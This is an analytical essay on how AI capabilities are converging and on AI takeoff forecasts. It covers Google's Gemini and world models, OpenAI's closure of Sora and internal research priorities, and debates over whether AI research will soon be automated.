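The Gemini brand covers models that do very different jobs. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts video but outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) built on an earlier language model to improve reasoning about physical scenes, also outputs only text. The table compares both with the world models.

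| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
| Gemini Omni Flash, at launch | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound |
| Genie 4 | Text, images, the user's controls | Interactive video with sound |
| Atlas | Text, images, video, 3D | Images, video, 3D scenes |

All five models take in several kinds of data, but none produces all the kinds that the others do. One reason may be that describing a video is easier than making one. A model can answer a question about a falling cup while ignoring the wallpaper, but it has to draw the wallpaper if it generates the scene. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text helped models describe images but interfered with drawing them, which is consistent with this explanation.

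Google may also sell separate models because large general models are expensive to run, and it might continue to do so even if it could train one that did everything.

None of the models in the table directly controls a robot's motors. Google develops other models for that, and text instructions have to pass through them before the robot moves.

### What Google's leaders expect

Brin said that "all of these things are converging to the same general models". Google used to need a specialised model for each kind of problem, but its main language models can now match or beat specialised ones at maths and some scientific questions. Brin had not expected this when the work began. He attributed the change partly to transfer, saying that training on code can help with maths and that learning to process images may help with written geometry problems. The training experiments give some support to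 both examples, though the effects varied between models. Brin said that predicting how proteins fold still required a specialised model.

Brin thinks of AGI as AI that can improve itself, but conceded that people who define it as AI that can do anything a person can do are probably "more correct". World models are essential to AGI in the second sense, because people act in the physical world. They matter less for self-improvement, so a takeoff driven by automated AI research could begin while world models are still poor.

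Hassabis emphasizes the physical world more. He told Semafor that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world", and that AI will almost certainly need to plan in pictures as well as in text. A person arranging furniture, for example, can picture the sofa against each wall without using words. Hassabis also said that Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, was testing models that would let a car simulate dangerous situations before encountering them.

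Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, was more cautious in an interview published in Chinese translation as 凤凰网科技's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026). He said that language models had already learned much of what people have written down, but that images and video contain much other knowledge. He said Google had seen some useful transfer from one kind of data to another, but he doubted that video had had its "GPT moment", a breakthrough like the one that came from training on huge amounts of text.

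Vinyals described an old ambition in machine learning: to train a model on images and video alone and have it learn as much about the world as a language model learns from text. Ideally, the model would infer something like the law of gravity from videos of falling objects. In practice, developers rely on captioned videos, because captions connect what a video shows to concepts the model can express in words. Only a small share of all video is captioned, so most of it remains hard to use. Vinyals thought research on learning without captions was at an early stage, and he wasn't sure that general AI needed it.

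If Vinyals is right, AI's physical understanding could jump sharply once somebody finds the method. The videos and many of the computers already exist, so progress might be limited mainly by the missing idea. A capability that has merged gradually so far could therefore still finish merging abruptly.

All three men have an interest in presenting Google's products as steps towards general AI. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* called world models "a key stepping stone along the path to AGI" in 2025, and Google DeepMind used almost the same phrase for Genie 4 a year later. The phrase expresses the company's hopes and does not measure progress. Vinyals's remarks deserve more weight than most because he was admitting a shortcoming in a product Google had launched the day before.

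### Looking right and being right

Some scientists doubt that a model understands the physical world just because it can generate convincing video. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and the contact between hand and cup. He considers this far more complex than predicting the next word.

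The difference matters most when several outcomes look equally natural. A cup nudged near the edge of a table may fall or stop just in time, depending on its weight, the push and the friction. A film director can use a video of either outcome, but a robot needs a prediction of what would really happen. A model trained to produce realistic footage may be unable to predict this, because the footage it learned from rarely shows how much a cup weighs.

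Asking questions in words is a poor way to test whether a world model understands gravity because, as Vinyals pointed out, once developers add language to the model, it can repeat explanations it has read. He thought researchers might instead try to match a world model's internal concepts with a language model's, or measure how well the world model's predictions guide a machine's movements, but he didn't know of a worked-out test for matching concepts. A simpler check would be to film people nudging hundreds of different cups, stop each video before the outcome, and compare the model's predictions with what happened.

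Current world models can be useful even if the sceptics are right. A simulation that gets the friction of a cup wrong can still help a robot plan a route through a kitchen. Vinyals expects world models to help with general planning before they help with precise movement. Handling objects requires accurate predictions of force and touch, and he said that data on touch barely exist. Better video generation would not supply that data, so grasping could remain a bottleneck long after generated video becomes indistinguishable from real footage.

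### Order and pace

Developers first built models that could take in several kinds of data. They then combined separate visual skills, as in Atlas, and began using language models to direct world models, as in Genie 4. Fine physical control is furthest behind. This order is roughly what one would expect from the training experiments, since transfer was strong from text to image understanding and weak from web data to robot movement.

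Google announced Genie 3 in August 2025 and offered it to paying subscribers in the United States about six months later. Genie 4 reached subscribers 22 days after its announcement. The combination of world models and language models has developed publicly over more than a year, with useful versions on sale along the way. This fits Christiano's expectation that cruder systems would arrive before powerful ones.

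But release dates can make progress look more gradual than it is. When Google launched Omni in May, the model could already change what people said in a video, but Google withheld that ability while it studied how to release it safely. A company could finish a fully merged model and release its abilities one at a time, or keep it for internal research. Outsiders would see gradual product releases after the underlying capability had jumped.

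The sample is also tiny. Two of the three main products come from Google, which has an unusually strong reason to combine language and world models because it owns a leading one of each. OpenAI, by contrast, closed Sora, its video generator. Language and video may also be easier to merge than other pairs of capabilities, because transformers can process both and the internet supplies enormous amounts of each, while no comparable supply of data exists for touch.

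## Company record: how revenue steers research

OpenAI ran short of computing power and closed its video generator, Sora, in 2026. It had promoted Sora as research towards general AI as well as a product, but it is hard to tell whether the closure set back research.

### From world simulator to social app

OpenAI introduced Sora in February 2024. *Video generation models as world simulators* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how Sora learned from videos and images cut into small patches of space and time, and could generate a minute of video. It concludes that making such models larger is a promising way to build general simulators of the physical world. On Sora's launch page, OpenAI called the ability to understand and simulate the real world "an important milestone for achieving AGI".

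Sora 2 followed in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), earlier video generators might teleport a missed basketball into the hoop to satisfy the request, while in Sora 2 the ball would bounce off the backboard. OpenAI considered this ability to model failure extremely important, since a useful simulator has to show failures as well as successes.

OpenAI released the model in a social app that let people put themselves and their friends into short videos. Its only plan for making money from the app was to eventually let users pay for extra videos when computing power was short. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, and Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to it and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is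 shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the last day for outside developers to use the model in their own software. The Disney deal collapsed before any money changed hands, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

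### Stated and reported reasons

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, cited the company's narrower focus and growing demand for computing power as reasons for closing the app. The spokesperson added that Sora's research team would continue to work on world simulation for robotics. Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote publicly that the company should put more effort into projects that were starting to work, such as its coding assistant, Codex.

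MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) repeats a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that closing Sora would free resources for the next generation of models. According to The Decoder's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sora cost about $1 million a day, that its users had fallen from about a million to 500,000, and that OpenAI had cancelled training runs for new video models. Tangermann's *Slopped Out* relates that the Journal also reported that executives wanted the computing power for coding and business products. The Journal did not think the cost or the copyright disputes were decisive.

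OpenAI's finances make that believable. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, less than 3% of the $13.1 billion OpenAI earned in 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*. OpenAI had also raised more than $120 billion from investors. It could have paid for Sora, but it couldn't get enough chips for everything it wanted to do.

Altman has since blamed himself for part of the shortage. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI bought too little computing power because the financial markets had unnerved him. He also said that Sora would have been very successful. That is a generous view, since the app had lost half its users, but his account fits the others in that OpenAI chose a product with better prospects over Sora.

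The Sora app was itself a product, which weakens Sora as an example of products taking resources from research. If OpenAI had closed only the app, without cutting the research, general research would have lost nothing.

### Why pictures survived and video did not

OpenAI gave up its video generator, Sora, but kept its image generator. Its president, Greg Brockman, explained why in an April 2026 interview (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Image generation and spoken conversation run on the same GPT technology as ChatGPT, so both benefit from improvements to the core model and the systems around it. He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" and said that developing two branches with limited computing power was very hard.

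If other companies reason in the same way, commercial pressure will be strongest against the most modular capabilities. A skill that shares a network with a profitable product costs little extra to keep, but one that needs its own network, training runs and specialists must bring in enough revenue to justify its cost, even if general AI will eventually need it. AI would then become more uneven, as the skills that share a network advanced together and the others fell further behind.

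But video may not need its own branch. Google's Omni produces video, and Sergey Brin says the company trains it exactly as it trains Gemini. If that is roughly right, OpenAI could return to video later by adding it to its main model, and the separate branch might have been temporary.

Video models also need a lot of chip time once they are in use. Leiphone's *Sora 为什么输给 Codex？* argues that Sora lost to Codex because its computing work was hard to share out. A video is divided into patches across time, height and width, so doubling all three produces eight times as many patches. The model must process every patch in each round of noise removal, so each video occupies a group of chips for a long time.

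Codex also uses a great deal of computing power, but in short bursts. If it has read 100,000 tokens of code and then runs a test that produces another 3,000, it can reuse most of its earlier calculations and process mainly the new tokens. While the test runs on ordinary processors, the AI chips can work for other customers. Leiphone's reconstruction gives a technical reason why a company short of chips might prefer coding to video, though it doesn't establish which product would have made more money per chip.

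### What happened to the research

OpenAI called world simulation a milestone on the way to AGI, then took computing power away from its main project in that area. People who think markets slow general research can cite this decision as evidence, while those who think markets help can reply that the team no longer had to run a social network and could concentrate on robots.

OpenAI's statements support the second reading, but they don't include how many people or chips the robotics work received. The other evidence suggests a cut. The cancelled training runs would have produced the next video models, and The Decoder describes the remaining research as smaller in scale. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, announced his departure on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). World simulation probably became a larger part of the remaining team's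 work, while the total effort shrank.

Peebles went back to films. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported in September that he was starting a company with Katzenberg, a Hollywood producer, to train video models for film-makers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October that OpenAI was discussing giving the start-up enough access to Sora to customise it substantially and sell software built on it. Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* adds that the deal was not final and that OpenAI would receive a stake in the result.

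The "revival" would mean another company selling Sora to film studios. OpenAI might profit from the model without giving up many of its own chips. Video generation would continue, but this wouldn't necessarily help with robotics.

Podcast Alpha says OpenAI made the same kind of choice after GPT-3, its 2020 language model, when it dropped robotics to concentrate on what was working. Six years later, robotics was the stated purpose of the research that continued after Sora ended, so the company had only postponed its work in the field. When it returned, it had much better language models and video generators to draw on, but it had missed years of experience with physical machines.

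Other companies can also pursue research that one company drops. According to The Information's summary of the revival plan, Google and Elon Musk's xAI continued working on video while OpenAI withdrew. By October, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described a "quiet renaissance" in video AI. Investors had also put over $1 billion into each of World Labs and AMI Labs. OpenAI's decision therefore shows much more about how one company narrows its work than about whether the field does.

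### Long-term research at OpenAI

Sora's team had complained of neglect before the closure. In February 2026, ten current and former OpenAI employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). Altman had declared a "code red" the previous December, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent tests and Anthropic's Claude improved at coding.

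According to the article, researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing credits. Several people close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models often had their requests refused, or received too little to test their ideas properly. A refusal can end a project without anyone formally cancelling it. Too small an allocation can make an idea look worse than it is, because a small experiment may fail where a larger one would have worked.

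Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and that hundreds of projects were exploring questions beyond any single product.

Both accounts could be true. Research on language models can be long-term and foundational, and Chen said the company's research was heading towards an automated AI researcher. Suppose research always gets 60% of OpenAI's computing power, but the part of that used for other approaches falls from a fifth to a twentieth. Other approaches then drop from 12% of the company's total computing power to 3%. Chen could accurately say that most computing power still went to research, and the people working on other approaches could accurately say that their share had nearly disappeared. OpenAI's total computing power would have to quadruple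 for them to have as much as before.

The clearest individual case is Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning. Tworek wanted to study continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. Critics of the AI industry say it neglects general abilities of this kind. People close to Tworek said the leadership turned down his requests for more staff and computing power. He left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

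Money may not have been the main reason for the refusal. According to people familiar with the dispute, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising than Tworek's approach. A laboratory with no customers would also have to choose between its scientists' ideas. Commercial pressure may have made the choice harsher, since a company that wants the best model every quarter has less room for a project that might take three years. But if Pachocki was right, the refusal helped progress.

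The other two departures in the article have less to do with general AI. Andrea Vallone worked on how models should behave, and two people familiar with her exit said she had been given the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was putting work that promoted the company ahead of impartial research. Commercial pressure may have distorted research in both cases, but neither shows that it delayed a missing piece of general AI.

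### Departures elsewhere

Counting departures is a poor way to measure how much research a company has given up. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reports that Peebles left on the same day as Kevin Weil, whose OpenAI for Science group the company was dismantling, and Srinivas Narayanan, who worked on technology for business customers. The head of enterprise sales left in June (Fortune, 2026), and Simo stepped down in July. The business side was therefore losing leaders too, even if it was winning the argument over resources. Fortune also reports that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, but it gives no reason, so his exit can't be taken as a sign that Google was turning away from research.

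LeCun's departure from Meta may have had causes other than the company losing interest in science. The trade publication Capacity reports that he alleged Meta had "fudged" some test results for its language model Llama 4. The damage to trust led Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to sideline the company's generative AI team, and more people resigned.

That team was building Meta's commercial language models, though, so this is mainly an example of competition harming a product. If LeCun's account is right, pressure to look good on benchmarks led Meta to mislead itself about its progress, which could slow any kind of research. For LeCun's own research, leaving to start AMI Labs may have been the quickest way to get a large budget that nobody else could redirect.

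Researchers who leave to start a company have to hire a team, secure chips and rebuild tools that their old company already had. Some who leave will join a company with the same priorities, since The Next Web lists Anthropic and Meta among the places former OpenAI staff have gone.

### Whether revenue pays for more research

OpenAI's revenue is growing fast enough to test the argument that a smaller share of a larger budget can still be worth more. The Next Web put its annualized revenue at $25 billion in April 2026, 1.9 times the total for 2025. If the whole budget grew as fast, a line of research could fall from 10% of spending to just over 5% without losing funding. From what OpenAI's staff describe, the share for work unrelated to language models seems to have fallen further than that, but nobody has published the figures.

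OpenAI's revenue doesn't cover its costs. The Next Web reports a projected loss of $14 billion. If revenue for the year were $25 billion, OpenAI would spend about $39 billion, with more than a third of it coming from investors.

Money from investors is less secure than money from sales. City AM describes chipmakers and data-centre companies investing in AI developers that then buy their chips and services. If demand keeps growing, these deals let developers build sooner than their own revenue would allow. If growth slows, the same companies could run into trouble together. Research with no product attached would be an obvious cut, because stopping it wouldn't upset any customers.

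Companies also need time to turn money into chips. Brockman said OpenAI would not have enough computing power even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. Deciding how to divide that computing power was getting more painful as the models improved, because every improvement created more demand.

Products can slow research in the short run and speed it up later. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and gives 60 to research and 40 to customers. A new product becomes popular, customers need 60, and research falls to 40. Two years later, the revenue has paid for new data centres, and the company has 300 units. Even if customers still take 60% of them, research gets 120, twice what it had before the product became popular. Whether products appear to slow research or speed it up therefore depends on which year is studied.

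This works only if managers choose to spend the extra computing power on research. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the company's main advantage had shifted from research to its users' habits. ChatGPT had 800 million users, and many would probably stay even if a competitor's model were slightly better. That position gives a company more money for research but less need to do it. But when a rival's model overtook its own, OpenAI declared a "code red" and put more resources into models. Competition seems to have kept research spending high while narrowing what the money was spent on.

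### What the focus on coding has bought

OpenAI says it came late to coding as a product. Brockman said its models had long done well in programming competitions but had little exposure to the messy code that real companies use. From about mid-2025, the company built training exercises that included interruptions and other problems of everyday software work. In April, he said OpenAI had caught up with its competitors. By July, according to Podcast Alpha, Altman thought Codex had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Code, since most of the best programmers he knew used Codex.

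These are executives praising their own product, and a better coding assistant does not necessarily mean faster AI research. OpenAI's figures for its own research are more relevant. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, the seven months after the company announced Sora's closure. The best independent evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic, which focused on coding and business customers earlier than OpenAI did, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Together, OpenAI's figures and METR's estimate make it likely that the focus on coding has sped up at least the parts of AI research that consist of programming and experiments with clear results.

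Closing Sora probably contributed very little to OpenAI's progress in coding. If running Sora cost $365 million a year and OpenAI was spending about $39 billion, the closure freed less than 1% of the company's spending, not counting the cancelled training runs. Even if Codex received all of that money, the effect on coding would be hard to detect. Video research could lose most of its budget from the same decision.

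The trade-off could still be worthwhile for general AI, unless physical prediction turns out to be a bottleneck. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", and said that the field forces companies to make bets. But he was confident that text models would lead to AGI, in which case neglecting other approaches would only delay them.

### Companies with nothing to compare them to

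Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have built in 2026 without customers, investors or rivals. It might have used more of its computing power for world simulation, but it might also have had far less computing power, because investors would have had little reason to give it more than $120 billion.

Comparing Google, Anthropic and OpenAI can't isolate the effect of specialising, because there are only three of them and they differ in many other ways. Google sells both language models and world models, Anthropic has concentrated on language and code, and OpenAI has moved from Google's strategy towards Anthropic's. Google can also fund research from its older businesses, so it can keep projects that OpenAI has to drop. If Google reached general AI first, the reason might be its broad research or its having more money. Success at Anthropic might likewise come from its focus or from the people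 who chose to work there.

Comparing projects within a company is misleading too, because executives tend to cut the ones that are already struggling, as Sora was. The surviving projects would probably have done better anyway, so focusing on them would seem to work even if it had no effect. Interviews have the opposite bias, since people whose projects lost resources have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who got what they asked for.

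OpenAI's system of computing credits could provide a fairer comparison. If executives score applications before dividing up the credits, some projects must narrowly miss the cut while others of nearly the same quality make it. Researchers could follow both groups for several years, including people who took a rejected idea to another company, and count how many ideas later became part of a leading model. If the rejected ideas did equally well elsewhere after a short delay, commercial pressure would mostly be moving research between companies. If they disappeared, or came back years later as robotics did at OpenAI, the delay to general AI could be serious. Only OpenAI has the records for such a study, and it would have to publish results that might embarrass it.

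## Forecasts: past predictions and present expectations

Forecasts are weaker evidence than experiments or sales figures, because they record what people expect and nobody has yet seen a takeoff. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AI experts have no track record of predicting general AI. Past forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, although the data are limited. People in the same organisation with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

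Old forecasts are useful because people can now check some of them. Readers can at least use new ones to see which assumptions about uneven capabilities lead to which dates.

### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2023, a reviewer read about 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and scored the predictions that later events had tested. Hanson came out slightly ahead. Yudkowsky had been right that Cyc was a dead end, and was probably right that AI would arrive before anyone copied a human brain into a computer. The reviewer thought Hanson had been right that AI systems could share what they learned and that developers could reuse each other's improvements.

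Developers had settled on neural networks, mostly transformers, so an improvement to the transformer could help with speech, images and text. They could also adapt a language model to handle pictures, or average the parameters of two versions of an image model. Some commenters still thought Yudkowsky had won the argument about shared learning. They said that developers mostly retrained systems instead of reusing old ones, and that averaging worked only for networks with the same starting point and early training. If two models had each learned a different fact, nobody could easily copy either fact to the other model.

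The evidence up to 2026 supports Hanson on methods and Yudkowsky on learned content. Companies now use transformers to build chatbots, video generators and 3D models. A new model can learn from a stronger model's answers, but that takes another round of training. A project would therefore struggle to keep a better method to itself for long. But nobody can merge two companies' finished models into a general AI overnight.

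The reviewer found it harder to judge who was right about human knowledge but leaned slightly towards Hanson, and one commenter thought Hanson had clearly won. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at Go without studying human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools that could do this. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people had written.

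Language models still start from human writing, but in maths they have gone beyond it. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Nobody had published a solution for it to imitate. Models therefore seem to need human knowledge to start, but it doesn't seem to limit how far they can go, at least where a computer can check the answers.

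Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights to reach human level, and perhaps only one or two, while Hanson expected it to take thousands of small improvements. The reviewer sided with Hanson, partly because Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A critic answered that most of the difference came from extra computing power, and predicted that a very simple program would match GPT-4 within two or three years. Yudkowsky has also said he predicted that simple designs would generalise widely, but the reviewer couldn't find a clear statement of this in the debate.

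Newer evidence supports both men. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) notes that researchers invented the transformer for translation, then found that it worked for predicting text and generating images. Developers first tested reasoning models on school maths and simple code, and the models later proved useful in many other fields. Two ideas with such wide effects fit Yudkowsky's view. But Dwarkesh Patel also worked with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, to compare training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did, and that most of the gain came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which looks more like Hanson's steady accumulation.

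Yudkowsky's forecasts were least accurate about computing power. In 2008 he guessed that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, and developers still want more. His defenders reply that companies are using large amounts of computing power to find programs that could be much smaller. Even so, an AI that needs a data centre can't take off unnoticed in a private home.

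One commenter on the scoring said that a prediction people still dispute after its date has passed may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. This applies especially to predictions about the number of insights, since neither man said how to count them.

### Christiano's revenue test

In another online discussion in 2023, Paul Christiano proposed a more measurable test. If takeoff is gradual, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, they should earn less, but it isn't clear how much less. Christiano spread the fast view's prediction evenly over six powers of ten, from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, so takeoff was as likely to start with revenue between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

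Each tenfold rise in revenue without a takeoff rules out another sixth of that range. Christiano estimated revenue at about $1 billion in 2023, which ruled out two-sixths. Under the gradual view, revenue was expected to get that far, so the odds in favour of that view rose by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 2/6), or 1.5. He expected revenue to reach $10 billion in another two or three years. If revenue reached $100 billion without a takeoff, the factor would be 3.

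Revenue has grown at least as fast as Christiano expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue alone had reached $25 billion by April 2026. That rules out 57% of the range and raises the odds of gradual takeoff by a factor of 2.3, which would move someone who started at 50% to 70%. Including other companies' revenue would raise that probability further, but even $100 billion would only bring it to 75%.

One participant objected that the fast view doesn't predict earlier revenue, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays, and nobody counts that against the law. Christiano replied that the fast view must imply some limit, because if weaker AI earned $10 trillion a year, the world would change radically before general AI arrived. He is right, but revenue is still far below that limit. Someone who always expected weaker AI to become as important as the internet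 has little reason to change their mind yet.

The same participant argued that AI was always going to earn at least $1 billion. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. If the range starts at $1 billion, OpenAI's revenue rules out only 35% of it and the factor falls to 1.5. That would move an undecided person to about 60% confidence in gradual takeoff, so revenue so far is modest evidence for it.

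AI revenue could soon count against the gradual view. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), another essay by Patel, argues that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that could match human knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions. Even if OpenAI's $25 billion in revenue tripled every year, it would take about five and a half years to reach $10 trillion. If general AI arrived in two or three years and growth became explosive soon afterwards, weaker systems would probably have earned far less than the gradual view predicts.

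### Whether takeoff has begun

In a 2026 online discussion, one participant pointed out that AI had not visibly affected world economic growth. World output has not doubled within a four-year period, let alone within a single year, so by Christiano's economic test takeoff has not started, and the main disagreement about its speed remains untested.

Another participant thought takeoff had started, but not in the way people had imagined. People used to think of takeoff as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Instead, developers built systems that fall short of general AI but can do things most people once assumed would require it, and those systems already speed up programming and maths. In this view, the old models of takeoff were too simple because AI's abilities proved more uneven than expected.

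The first participant replied that Christiano had expected weaker AI to transform the world before very powerful AI arrived, and that this hasn't happened. If takeoff has begun, or if general AI is only a few years away, the takeoff looks like one Christiano would call fast.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him saying that his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled within the following year, there would be no time for the earlier four-year doubling that his 2018 definition of "slow" takeoff requires. Takeoff could still meet that definition if factories, laws and habits held the economy back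 for several years.

### What surveys add

The surveys that Sarma and colleagues review also show how much a forecast depends on what people are asked to predict. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, the median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In 2022, the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69.

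Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires companies to adopt AI as well as developers to build it. But 69 years is a very long delay, and rewording a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The gap is probably better evidence that the researchers hadn't reconciled their answers than that AI will take seven decades to spread.

A 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One-quarter of them gave an 81% chance, while another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one in 2026. One success doesn't prove that a 30% forecast was unreasonable, but this one came 14 years before the deadline. AI's effect on world output was still hard to see when it reached this milestone in maths, so forecasters need to predict how uneven progress will be as well as how fast.

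On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but it has to define general AI by specific tests, which are easier to meet than many common definitions. An AI could pass all of them and still lack an ability that many jobs require.

### Will progress in maths spread?

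Many forecasters brought their dates forward in November after METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* collects several of these changes and puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The new forecasts draw heavily on the same partly redacted report, so they are not independent.

Patel changed his mind more than most. In December 2025, he argued that companies wouldn't still be training models in separate skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, if they were close to an AI that learned as people do. By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

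His main reason is the speed of progress in maths. He accepts that AI is better at solving well-defined problems than at opening new fields, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand something, while AI companies want a model that performs better, and they can measure whether it does. An AI could be extremely useful to them by trying thousands of combinations of known ideas, even if it never had a profound idea of its own. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also expects AI to automate AI research as it has automated maths.

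AI companies are already delegating some of their research to AI. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer. However, these figures measure use, and researchers can use AI heavily on experiments that teach the company nothing.

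In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks a computer can check and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out research and write papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Kapoor et al. still expect fast progress, take the automation of AI research seriously, and plan to repeat the test with newer models. The rejections are evidence that agents who do well on well-defined tasks cannot yet do as well on whole research projects, but an agent might find a better way to train a model without being able to write a good paper.

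Patel discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, who raises Goodhart's law and thinks the hard part is deciding what to measure. Patel answers that general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

Those are reasonable measures of learning, but Patel's forecast depends on progress spreading from maths to AI research, and then from AI research to everything else. The first step is more plausible, since much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. To support the second, he compares GPT-3 with GPT-6. Both are narrow by human standards, but GPT-6 is far better at almost everything, and he expects automated research to fit that much progress into one year. But developers also had several years between those models to add chips and collect data. Better research methods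 alone might not have produced such broad gains, and they wouldn't necessarily supply the data on touch that robots lack.

### What might slow automated research

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who helped create the *GATE* model, doubts that better software can make up for a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively within three years under those limits. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. He thinks AI researchers would quickly fix weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data.

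Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about bottlenecks. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove the main ones, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident of that. Erdil is not confident that progress will be slow, either. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, AI will gain some physical skills more than a decade before his median date for full automation.

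Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that full automation of AI research will arrive sooner than he thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. AI's help had already roughly doubled the pace of progress, and a shortage of computing power for experiments had not cancelled the gain. That counts against economists who expected this bottleneck to limit progress almost immediately. Davidson still thinks it could do so later, or that researchers might need ever larger training runs to discover and benefit from new methods.

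Forecasters disagree about whether AI is progressing faster or slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR's findings put progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter pieces of real work than it predicted. Both could be right, since METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks and Naam's is for ordinary work. If AI continues to do better on well-specified tasks than on ordinary work, it might transform the parts of research that computers can check while people still do the rest.

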